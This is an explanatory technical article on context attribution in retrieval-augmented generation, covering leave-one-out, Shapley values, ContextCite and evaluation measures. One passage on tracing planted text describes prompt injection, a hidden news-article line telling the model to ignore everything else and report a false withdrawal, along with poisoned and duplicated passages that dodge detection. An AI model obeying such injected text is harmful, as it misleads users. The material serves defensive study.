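# Attributing generated answers to retrieved documents and context passages

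## What it means for a passage to have produced an answer

Context attribution means finding which parts of the text given to a language model led it to generate a particular answer. It comes up most often in retrieval-augmented generation, a common design for question-answering systems. Such a system uses the user's question to search a collection of documents, like web pages or a company's internal files, and places what it finds in front of the question. The model then generates an answer from the combined text. Developers choose this design to reduce fabricated answers and to give users sources to check the answers against.

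The context, which is the text supplied to the model, can run to hundreds of sentences, while the answer may depend on only one or two of them. The answer may also depend on none of them, because the model has in-weight knowledge, which it learned in training and can generate without any context. The finished answer looks the same in either case.

### Influence and support

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the context contains four passages. Passage A reads, "The bridge closed for repairs in 1987, fifty-four years after it opened." Passages B, C and D describe the earlier ferry, the bridge's tolls, and the length of its main span. The right answer is 1933, but the model answers 1987.

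Passage A influenced this answer, because the model would have been unlikely to generate 1987 without it. But passage A does not support the answer, since a careful reader would conclude from it that the bridge opened in 1933.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They observed that two research communities used "attribution" for unrelated techniques. One looked for sources that back up a model's output, and the other looked for training data that had shaped it. The paper calls the first relation corroborative (support) and the second contributive (influence).

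Support is a relation between two texts. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests for it. The loosest is whether the statement follows logically from the source, a stricter one is whether it paraphrases something in the source, and the strictest is whether the same words appear there. To apply the first two to a bare answer such as "1987", the evaluator has to combine it with its question and read it as "The bridge opened in 1987". None of these tests involves the model, so the results would be the same if a different model had generated the same answer.

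Influence depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues first defined it for training data, by comparing a model with a counterfactual model trained without the source in question. In an appendix, they extended the idea to supplied text by asking what the model's output would be if the source had not been in the context. This comparison takes far less computation because it requires no retraining. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned this version into a working definition, under which removing a passage that led to a statement should make the model noticeably less likely to generate that statement.

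A document can also support an answer without having produced it. If a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document which states that the capital is Berlin, the document supports the answer "Berlin". But the model very probably had the answer already, and removing the document may change almost nothing. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* to argue that a self-citation, a reference that the model itself writes, is faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Whether the answer is true is a separate question, since a correct answer can have citations that do not support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out.

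### What people want attribution for

One purpose of finding the passage that produced an answer is to check the answer. A reader who doubts "1987" could read the whole context, but a method that points to passage A leaves only one sentence to check, and the misreading is then obvious. A search for supporting passages would return nothing, because no passage supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say they study influence because it leads readers to the model's misreading, which they can use to correct the statement.

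Developers who debug a system need to know where an error came from. If a passage influenced a false statement and also supports it, the retrieved document is wrong, and the fix is to change the collection or the search. If a passage influenced the statement without supporting it, the model misread sound material. If no passage influenced the statement, the model probably drew on knowledge stored in its weights or made the statement up, and better documents may not help. Developers need to check both influence and support to tell these cases apart. Worledge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about debugging with training data. Methods that measure influence can flag sources whose content is unrelated to the output, and removing those sources may not change the output's meaning.

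The third purpose is tracing planted text. An attacker who can edit a web page can add an injected instruction, which is text meant to make the model follow someone other than the user. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a news article with a hidden line that tells the model to ignore everything else and announce that a candidate has left the race. An attacker can also plant a poisoned passage, which states something false so that the model repeats it. A search for passages that support the false answer would find the poisoned passage, along with any honest passage that happens to agree. An injected instruction may support no part of the answer, so the same search could miss it. When either attack works, the answer depends on the planted text.

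### The probability of a fixed answer

To measure influence, an evaluator needs to know how likely a model is to generate a given answer. Language models already calculate the probabilities needed for this. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

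The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose the model splits the year "1987" into two tokens, "19" and "87". Given the full context and the question, it assigns "19" a probability of 0.90. Given "19" as well, it assigns "87" a probability of 0.89. The probability of the answer "1987" is then 0.90 × 0.89, or about 0.80.

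Multiplying many such probabilities gives an extremely small number, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of 0.90 and 0.89 are about −0.11 and −0.12, and the log-probability of the answer is their sum, about −0.22. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely answers.

To test the effect of removing passage A, the evaluator feeds the original answer back to the model and reads off the probability of each token, as in the experiments of *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). This has two practical advantages over asking the model to answer again without the passage and comparing the two replies. First, sampled replies can differ by chance even when the context has not changed, whereas the probability of a fixed answer does not vary in that way. Second, the probability registers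 partial effects. If removing a passage lowers the probability of "1987" from 0.80 to 0.55, the passage clearly mattered, even though the model will still usually generate "1987".

Scoring an existing answer takes little compute. One forward pass, meaning one run of the model over a text, gives the next-token probability at every position. A fifty-token answer that takes about fifty successive steps to generate can therefore be scored in a single pass, which is why the compute used by attribution methods is measured in forward passes.

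The drawback of log-probability is that it applies to a particular wording. Worledge and colleagues discuss a model that gives the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers". If the model would have generated "3,475,000 meters" without some source, removing that source lowers the probability of the original wording, although the claim is the same. If it would have generated "At least 3,000 kilometers" instead, the claim itself changes. Measures based on log-probability count both cases as influence. Worledge and colleagues proposed telling them apart by comparing the meanings of the two outputs, but knew of no one who had done this for language models by 2023.

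### The formal definition

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define context attribution as follows. There is a language model, a context $C$ divided into $d$ passages $s_1, \dots, s_d$, a query $Q$, and a response $R$ that the model generated from $C$ and $Q$. A context attribution method is a function $\tau$ that returns one real number per passage:

$$\tau(s_1, \dots, s_d) \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

Each number is the passage's attribution score, and a higher score is meant to indicate a larger contribution to the response. For the bridge question, $d$ is 4 and a method might return 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for passages A to D. Scores may be negative, which makes sense for a passage that counts against the answer. The definition allows any way of computing the scores.

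A passage can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or even a single word. Retrieved documents have natural boundaries, but in prompts without them the designer must decide where to divide the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences, so their test contexts averaged about 32 passages for news articles and 166 for whole Wikipedia articles, and the longest had 872. Using smaller passages locates the origin of a statement more precisely, but leaves more of them to score.

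The definition leaves open how to decide that no passage mattered. Ranking passages by score alone cannot settle this, because some passage always has the highest score, even when the model drew entirely on knowledge stored in its weights. Worledge and colleagues include a cutoff in their framework and count a source as an attribution only if its score is at least that high.

Testing this requires a precise definition of removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write $\text{ABLATE}(C, v)$ for the context after removal, where $v$ has one entry per passage, 0 if the passage is deleted and 1 if it is kept. Deleting only passage A corresponds to $v = (0, 1, 1, 1)$. They delete the passage's tokens from the text, but note that one could replace them with a placeholder instead. In one of their datasets, where every document has a title, they also had to decide when to delete the title, and they kept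 it as long as at least one sentence of its document remained.

Responses often contain several sentences with different origins, so it is usually more informative to attribute one statement at a time. If the statement consists of tokens $r_i$ to $r_j$ of the response, the quantity to measure is

$$\log p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

which is the log-probability of the statement given the context, the query and everything in the response before it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, put it as a matter of bookkeeping: whatever precedes the chosen span counts as input. The earlier sentences stay in place under every removal, and only the context changes.

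Holding the earlier part of an answer fixed can hide a passage's indirect influence. Suppose the model answers the bridge question with "The bridge opened in 1987. It is therefore a product of the 1980s." To attribute the second sentence, the evaluator deletes passage A but keeps the first sentence. The second follows from the first, so its probability barely changes, and passage A gets a score near zero. Yet without passage A the model would probably have written neither sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) raises this kind of objection to methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence at each step of generation. It proposes a graph that also records how generated text influences later text, and combines influence along the paths from the prompt to the output. The difference is small for a short factual answer but could be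 large for a long chain of reasoning, where most sentences build on earlier ones.

### The top-k log-probability drop

Two measures have become standard for judging whether a method's scores reflect influence. The top-k log-probability drop asks what happens to the answer when the evaluator deletes the $k$ passages that the method scored highest:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v_{\text{top-}k}), Q)$$

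Here $v_{\text{top-}k}$ has zeros for those $k$ passages and ones elsewhere. Suppose $k = 1$ and a method ranks passage A first. The answer "1987" has a probability of 0.80 with the full context and 0.08 without passage A. The logarithms are −0.22 and −2.53, so the log-probability drops by 2.30. If a rival method ranked the toll passage first, removing that passage might lower the probability only from 0.80 to 0.78, a log-probability drop of 0.03. On this answer, the first method was far better at finding what the model relied on.

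The drop depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference. Falls from 0.80 to 0.08 and from 0.010 to 0.001 are both tenfold, so both give 2.30. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues called a passage relevant to a statement if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, which corresponds to 0.69. Because log-probabilities add over tokens, a long statement can show a much larger drop than a short one, so comparisons between methods are fair only on the same statements with the same $k$. In their benchmark, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues set $k$ to 1, 3 and 5, scored every sentence of a response separately and averaged the results.

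The measure ignores the order of passages within the top $k$ and the scores of those ranked lower. A method that ranks passage A first and orders the other three at random gets a perfect score at $k = 1$.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores together. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for methods that trace a model's predictions to its training data, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues later applied it to context. The evaluator repeatedly removes a random subset of the passages. For each removal, the evaluator adds up the scores of the remaining passages and treats the sum as the method's prediction, with a higher sum meaning that the answer should still be likely. The evaluator then measures the actual probability of the answer under each removal and computes the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and measurements.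 This correlation compares only the order of the two lists, and it equals 1 when the orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

With the scores given above for the bridge question (2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1), four random removals might turn out like this:

| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability of "1987" | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
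| A, B | 2.8 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| A, D | 2.1 | 2 | 0.70 | 2 |
| B, C | 1.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 4 |
| C, D | 0.6 | 4 | 0.09 | 3 |

The method ranks the first two removals correctly and swaps the last two. The rank differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1 in size, and their squares add up to 2. For $n$ removals without ties, the Spearman formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the rank difference for removal $i$. With $n = 4$ this gives 1 − 12/60, so the LDS is 0.8. Four removals make a very coarse test, in which a single swap of neighbours costs 0.2, and a serious evaluation needs more. It cannot try them all, however. Four passages allow 16 combinations of kept and deleted passages, and 32 passages allow more than four billion.

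The LDS can compare methods whose scores come in different units, because only the order counts. But it assumes that the passages' contributions add up. If two passages matter only in combination, as when one names a person and the other gives that person's birthplace, there may be no set of separate scores that ranks every removal correctly. An LDS below 1 can therefore mean either that the scores are poor or that no set of scores could rank every removal correctly.

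Both measures test only whether a method puts passages and removals in the right order, so doubling all its scores would change neither measure. They don't establish what a score of 2.0 means, so anyone who wants a cutoff for "no passage influenced this" has to calibrate it separately. Both also treat removal as the ground truth. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) criticise this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* because deleting a passage leaves the knowledge stored in the model's weights untouched.

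## Leave-one-out: removing one passage at a time

The most direct way to measure influence is to take one passage out of the context, leave everything else alone, and see how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. That fall is the passage's leave-one-out score:

$$\tau_{\text{LOO}}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

Here $C \setminus \{s_i\}$ is the context without passage $s_i$. In the bridge example, passage A scores 2.30 and the toll passage scores 0.03. If removing the passage about the main span raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.81, that passage would score −0.01.

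### Why n passages need n + 1 forward passes

The evaluator first scores the answer with the full context. This gives the first term of the formula, which is the same for every passage. The second term needs its own run of the model for each passage, because each removal leaves a different context. The evaluator deletes $s_1$ and runs the model again, puts $s_1$ back, deletes $s_2$, and so on. Scoring $n$ passages therefore takes $n + 1$ forward passes, which is 5 for the bridge question and 873 for the longest context in the tests of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

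Attributing more statements takes almost no extra computation, because the same $n + 1$ passes yield separate scores for every sentence of the answer.

However, each added passage requires another forward pass and makes the other passes longer. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) puts the total at about $2PTn(n-1)$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters and $n$ passages of $T$ tokens each, so doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the computation. For long contexts, this can take far more computation than generating the answer did, which is why the paper develops approximations that need less.

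No method can beat leave-one-out on one standard measure, the top-k log-probability drop at $k = 1$. That drop is the leave-one-out score of the passage a method ranks first, so ranking by that score maximizes it. The guarantee does not extend to larger $k$.

### What it means to remove a passage

Deleting a passage's tokens shifts all later text to earlier positions. Replacing them with a placeholder of the same length keeps the later text in position, but the model then processes the placeholder, and a phrase like "text removed" adds information to the context.

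An evaluator with access to the model's internals can instead mask attention. Attention is how a transformer, the usual design for language models, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Masking sets the weight on the removed passage's tokens to zero, so later tokens receive nothing from them. The mask must apply to all later tokens, not only those of the answer, because the passages in between could otherwise pass on information from the removed passage. Masking then has the same effect as deletion, except that the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

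All three procedures can create a context unlike the text the model normally processes. Suppose one sentence introduces the bridge by name and the next begins "It opened in 1933". If the evaluator deletes the first sentence, "It" refers to nothing, and the probability of the answer "1933" may fall. Part of that fall is genuine influence, since the deleted name linked the date to the bridge. But part of it may only reflect how the model handles broken text, and the score doesn't separate the two.

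How much this matters depends on the size of the passages. A context with one whole document missing is ordinary input, since a search that returned five documents could easily have returned four. A paragraph with one sentence missing is less ordinary, and a sentence with one word missing is often ungrammatical. The problem affects leave-one-out less than methods that remove half the context at once. An evaluator can check for it by removing sentences unrelated to the question. If those removals also lower the probability, the act of removing text is itself contributing to the scores.

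### Passages that repeat each other

Leave-one-out fails more seriously when several passages contain the same information. The examples below use differences in probability instead of log-probability, as Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) do in *TracLLM*, because the arithmetic is easier to follow. The conclusions would be the same with log-probabilities.

Suppose five retrieved news pages all give the same release date for a television series. The model generates that date with probability 0.9 if at least one of the five pages is present, and 0.1 if none is. Removing any one page leaves four others, so the probability stays at 0.9 and every page has a leave-one-out score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The pages would get the same scores if the model had ignored the context. Removing up to four pages at a time would also show no change.

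Search engines tend to return overlapping documents because they select documents about the same thing. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents collected for a single query are prone to overlap. In copyright, *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers two owners whose training data are nearly identical, and points out that both would score close to zero and might get no royalties. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), leave-one-out fails for the same reason when AI agents have identical clones. An attacker can also create duplicates deliberately by planting the same text several times, and Wang and colleagues found that leave-one-out then missed most of the planted passages.

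The single-passage test avoids this failure. The evaluator gives the model each passage alone and records the probability of the answer. In the release-date example, every page scores 0.9. The test also takes much less compute than leave-one-out, since each forward pass covers one passage instead of nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues split documents averaging about 11,000 words into 100-word passages and measured about 4 seconds per document for the single-passage test and 192 seconds for leave-one-out.

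A high score on the single-passage test means little without a baseline. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training will give "Berlin" a high probability whichever passage it is given. The evaluator therefore has to compare each score with the answer's probability with no context, which is 0.1 in the release-date example.

### Passages that the model needs together

The single-passage test fails when an answer depends on combining passages. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another states that Bob is taller than Charlie. Suppose the model answers "Alice is taller than Charlie" with probability 0.9 given both passages and 0.1 given one or neither. Each passage alone then scores 0.1, the same as an empty context.

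Leave-one-out detects both passages, because removing either one cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, giving each a score of 0.8. The two scores add up to 1.6, although the passages together raised the probability by only 0.8, because each score includes the whole gain.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides the gain among the passages. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns a joint payoff and has to share it. Here the players are the passages, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the passages in the set $S$. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ passages, the Shapley value of passage $i$ is

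$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the gain from adding passage $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the passages in $S$ come before $i$ when we add all the passages to the context in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from adding passage $i$ over all such orders.

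In the release-date example, the first page added raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other four don't change it. Each page comes first in one fifth of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16. In the height example, the first passage added has no effect, and the second raises the probability by 0.8. Each passage comes second in half the orderings, so its Shapley value is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4.

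| | Leave-one-out | Single-passage test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pages, any one of which is enough | 0 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Two passages that the model needs together | 0.8 | 0.1 (no gain) | 0.4 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.8 in both examples, the full difference between having all the passages and having none. This is one of four conditions that *MaxShapley* (2025) sets out for retrieved sources, and only the Shapley values satisfy all four. Under the other three, interchangeable passages get equal values, a passage that never changes the payoff gets zero, and the values for the sum of two payoffs are the sums of the values for each payoff.

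Computing the value exactly requires the probability of the answer for every subset of the passages, which is 1,024 subsets for ten passages and over a million for twenty. Evaluators usually estimate it instead by adding the passages one by one in a random order, recording how much the probability rises at each step, and averaging over many orders. The random order only determines which subsets to test, so the passages can keep their usual order in the prompt.

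Each ordering takes $n - 1$ new forward passes, since the empty and full contexts are the same every time. With 100 passages, ten orderings need 992 forward passes, against 101 for leave-one-out. Ten orderings is also a small sample. A page in the release-date example gets credit only when it comes first, so there is a $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, chance that it never does and scores zero, as it would under leave-one-out.

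### Choosing between the rules

Leave-one-out is the right rule for predicting what would happen if one passage were missing. For example, a developer who finds a faulty document may want to know whether deleting it would correct the answer. If four other documents repeat the error, deleting it would not correct the answer, so the document's score should be zero.

The single-passage test is good for finding text that can produce the answer by itself, such as an injected instruction. It also complements leave-one-out. A passage that scores near zero on leave-one-out but far above the baseline by itself probably has a duplicate elsewhere in the context. A passage that scores high on leave-one-out but near the baseline by itself probably works only in combination with others.

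The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit or money because the shares add up exactly to the total. *MaxShapley* proposes it for crediting the sources behind generated search results, and *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes it for dividing revenue among documents. But the Shapley value rewards duplication. If one publisher in the release-date example owned four of the five identical pages, that publisher would get four fifths of the credit.

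This score is also harder to interpret than the others. A value of 0.16 could belong to one of five pages that are each enough for the answer, or to a single passage that always raises the probability by 0.16. Adding copies of a page lowers the value of each copy, which falls to 0.016 when there are fifty. An evaluator who flags only passages above a fixed cutoff could therefore miss an attack because the attacker planted more text.

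### Comparing whole output distributions

Ordinary leave-one-out uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) compares these full distributions with and without each sentence of the context.

They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $P$ and $P'$ lie from their average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + P')$:

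$$\text{JSD}(P, P') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P'(t)\log\frac{P'(t)}{M(t)}$$

The sums run over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. The score of sentence $s_i$ adds up the divergence at every position $j$ of the answer:

$$\text{JSD}(s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \text{JSD}\bigl(P_j, P_j^{(-i)}\bigr)$$

where $P_j$ is the distribution given the full context and $P_j^{(-i)}$ the distribution without $s_i$. In both cases the model also reads the answer up to position $j$. With natural logarithms, the divergence at one position is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 0.69. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, and removing a sentence changed their probabilities from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.08 and 0.92, the divergence would be about 0.30.

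Li and colleagues prefer this measure because it is bounded. A log-probability drop has no upper limit, so one token that becomes nearly impossible after a removal can dominate the score of the whole sentence. However, the divergence is never negative, so a sentence that counted against the answer can get the same positive score as one that favoured it. A sentence can also score high by changing which alternatives were likely while the probability of the actual answer stayed the same, even though it then has no influence under the definition based on the generated statement.

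One of the paper's arguments for using the Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't hold up. The paper rejects total variation distance because it measures how much probability moved but not where it went. In the paper's example, three tokens start at 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the third token to the second leaves the top choice unchanged, while moving 0.05 from the first to the second changes it, and total variation is the same for both shifts. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence does worse on this example, because it is about 0.018 for the harmless shift and only 0.0013 for the one that changes the output. The paper's experiments are better evidence, since on two datasets the divergence gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the alternatives tested.

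The main tests used four Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and three question-answering datasets. TyDi QA has questions about Wikipedia text, while Hotpot QA and MuSiQue have questions that require combining information from several documents. The baseline was ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which fits a surrogate model to the results of random removals. Li and colleagues gave it 256 forward passes per answer.

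| Dataset | Average sentences in context | ContextCite accuracy, range over four models | Jensen–Shannon accuracy, range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 4.8 | 70.7–77.5% | 76.6–84.1% |
| Hotpot QA | 51.1 | 54.8–70.4% | 67.0–82.3% |
| MuSiQue | 93.6 | 51.8–60.9% | 60.6–78.2% |

The Jensen–Shannon method was more accurate for every model on every dataset, by about 10.6 percentage points on average. However, accuracy here means agreement with the sentences that human annotators marked as supporting the answer. If a model based its answer on a misreading of an irrelevant sentence, and the method correctly identified that sentence, the result would count as an error.

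The method was also up to three times as fast, because it needs only one forward pass per sentence plus one for the full context. This advantage depends on giving ContextCite 256 passes. A context of five sentences has only 32 subsets, so most of those passes would repeat earlier ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran ContextCite with as few as 32 removals. At that setting, it would need fewer passes than the other method on the average Hotpot QA or MuSiQue context, though it might be less accurate.

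In the published examples, the method works as leave-one-out should. For a Hotpot QA question about where the grocery company that owns Tom Thumb is based, the excerpt placing the company, Albertsons, in Boise scored 6.73, and the excerpt linking Tom Thumb to Albertsons scored 6.14. The model needed both excerpts, as in the height example. For a question about the founders of a shipyard, the sentence that names them scored 41.86, and the next-highest sentence scored 0.12. A four-word answer cannot reach 41.86 under the formula as stated, so only the relative sizes are informative. The tiny scores for irrelevant sentences still suggest that deleting a sentence did little damage by itself in these cases. However, because the method removes only one sentence at a time, it would give all five pages in the release-date example a score of zero.

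Li and colleagues then applied the same comparison inside the model. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to convert the output of each head and block into a distribution over the vocabulary. They removed the highest-scoring sentence and ranked the heads and blocks by how much their distributions changed.

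The heads and feed-forward blocks that changed most were generally in the middle and upper layers. Gemma2-2B also had some in its lower layers on Hotpot QA and MuSiQue. In one example, Qwen2-1.5B answered that a mosquito has two wings. The probability of "wings" rose sharply after the feed-forward block of layer 23, and the probability of "two" rose sharply after those of layers 26 and 27. The logit lens may exaggerate the importance of late layers, because it often can't convert the outputs of early layers into meaningful words.

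To check the ranking, Li and colleagues masked the ten highest-ranked heads and measured how much the model's output changed. The average divergence was 2.23, compared with 1.53 when they masked ten heads at random. The random results had a reported spread of 0.76, larger than the gap between the averages, so this is only weak evidence that the method found the heads that matter.

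## ContextCite: a sparse linear model fitted to random removals

Leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every passage and doesn't show what happens when several passages are removed together. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes about half of the context at random, a few dozen times. It then fits a linear model that uses which passages remain to predict how likely the answer is. The linear model's weights are the attribution scores.

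### The procedure

The evaluator starts with a context of $d$ passages, a query and a fixed answer, and chooses a number of removals $n$.

1. Toss a fair coin for each passage to decide whether to keep it. The results form a vector $v_j$ of ones and zeros.
2. Run the model once on the remaining passages and read off the probability $f(v_j)$ of the original answer.
3. Convert this probability to a logit, $y_j = \log \frac{f(v_j)}{1 - f(v_j)}$.
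4. After $n$ removals, fit a linear model to the pairs $(v_j, y_j)$ with LASSO, a form of regression that favours solutions with few non-zero weights.
5. Return the weights as scores.

LASSO chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_j - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

where $v_{ji}$ is 1 if removal $j$ kept passage $i$. The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on the size of the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 throughout.

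The four removals listed earlier for the bridge question show roughly how this works. The two that kept passage A gave the answer "1987" probabilities of 0.78 and 0.70, with an average logit of 1.06. The two that deleted it gave 0.05 and 0.09, with an average logit of −2.63. The difference, 3.69, is a rough estimate of passage A's weight.

### Why the model predicts logits

A linear model can output any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A model fitted to probabilities might predict 1.2 for one set of passages and −0.3 for another. A logit can be any number. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 have logits of 2.20 and −2.20.

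Adding logits multiplies the odds, so a passage with a weight of 1.82 multiplies the odds of the answer by about six. The linear model assumes this factor is the same whichever other passages are present.

For a long answer, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability, because the probability of any exact wording is tiny. The two differ for short answers to which the model gives a probability near 1. A passage that raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the logit, as much as one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.01, but removing the first passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.009. A passage can therefore have a high ContextCite score even if removing it would make no visible difference to the output.

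### Why each passage has an even chance of removal

When a fair coin decides whether to keep each passage, every combination of passages is equally likely. Given enough removals and no penalty, a passage's weight is the average logit with the passage present minus the average logit with it absent. This equals the average gain from adding the passage to every combination of the others, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. It depends mostly on contexts that keep about half the passages. With 98 passages, for example, more than 95% of removals keep between 39 and 59. The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to contexts of every size.

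With even odds, 32 removals also keep each passage about 16 times and omit it about 16 times, so neither average is based on just a few runs. However, no run resembles the full context that produced the answer.

LIME, a 2016 method for explaining the output of classifiers, fits a similar linear model but gives more weight to removals that leave the input close to the original. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly an extension of LIME to generated text without this weighting. They also compared it with Kernel SHAP, which weights the removals so that the regression estimates Shapley values. On five datasets, removing ContextCite's top-ranked passages caused larger drops in log-probability than removing Kernel SHAP's, especially when the models were fitted to few removals. The drop in log-probability does not measure how fairly a method divides credit, so this result is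 not evidence against using Shapley values for that purpose.

### Why 32 removals can be enough for 98 sentences

In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B uses a 98-sentence Wikipedia article to describe the weather in Antarctica in January. ContextCite uses 32 removals, which give 32 equations for 98 weights and a constant. Ordinary least squares would generally have infinitely many exact solutions, and most of them would be meaningless.

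Each non-zero weight adds to the LASSO penalty, so a weight stays non-zero only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero, which is appropriate if the answer depends on only a few sentences.

If only one sentence matters, the probability of the answer rises and falls with that sentence's pattern of presence and absence over the 32 removals. Each removal rules out half of the remaining candidates on average, so without noise about seven removals would cut 98 candidates to one. When several sentences matter, their effects combine and the fit needs more removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the number needed grows as $O(k \log d)$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter. Going from 98 sentences to 872 multiplies the logarithm by only 1.5, but doubling $k$ doubles the number of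 removals needed. The formula omits a constant factor, so it explains why a small number of removals could work but doesn't establish that 32 is enough.

ContextCite tested whether $k$ is small on 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail, where the model summarizes news articles, and Natural Questions, where it answers search queries from Wikipedia articles. It removed each sentence individually and counted those whose removal changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. For 95% of statements, the count was at most 11 in the summaries and at most 6 in the answers, although some contexts had hundreds of sentences. When fitted to few removals, LASSO also predicted the effects of new removals more accurately than ordinary least squares did. But counting single removals misses duplicated sentences, because removing one copy leaves the others in place, so the true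 number of sentences that carry the relevant information may be higher.

In the Antarctica example, the fit assigned its two largest weights, 58.1 and 33.9, to sentences about McMurdo Station and the Antarctic Peninsula. The next-highest weight was 3.06. The measured logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, as a sparse linear model assumes.

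Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 removals take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. This is probably an overestimate for long contexts, because scoring an answer takes a single pass and each removal leaves, on average, only half of the context to process. The passes can also run in parallel and, as with leave-one-out, the same passes can be used to attribute every statement in the answer. But for a context with fewer than 32 sentences, leave-one-out needs no more passes than ContextCite.

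### Results on the 2024 benchmark

The main evaluation used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. It covered up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 removals and compared it with four baselines:

- leave-one-out;
- the average attention weight on each passage, over all heads and layers;
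- the gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the answer's log-probability is to small changes in the numerical representation of a passage;
- semantic similarity between each passage and the generated statement, according to a separate model.

With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines on both the top-k log-probability drop and the LDS, and more removals could improve it. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k drop at $k = 1$, so the paper's claim that ContextCite "consistently outperforms" the baselines can apply to leave-one-out only at larger $k$ and on the LDS.

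The ranking held on two more datasets and a third model, Mistral-7B. ContextCite also ranked first in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, with 32 removals and two datasets, but the only baselines in that test were attention and similarity.

ContextCite's LDS results call for some caution. The LDS tests scores on random removals, the same kind of data that ContextCite fits its weights to, which gives it an advantage over baselines not designed for this measure. Trinh and colleagues later tested ContextCite with measures based on whether the model still answers correctly.

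Averages also hide large differences between individual answers. The paper's appendix plots predicted against measured logits for 16 random examples from each of three datasets, using 256 removals. The rank correlations were as follows:

| Dataset | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | 0.749 | 0.95 | 0.987 |
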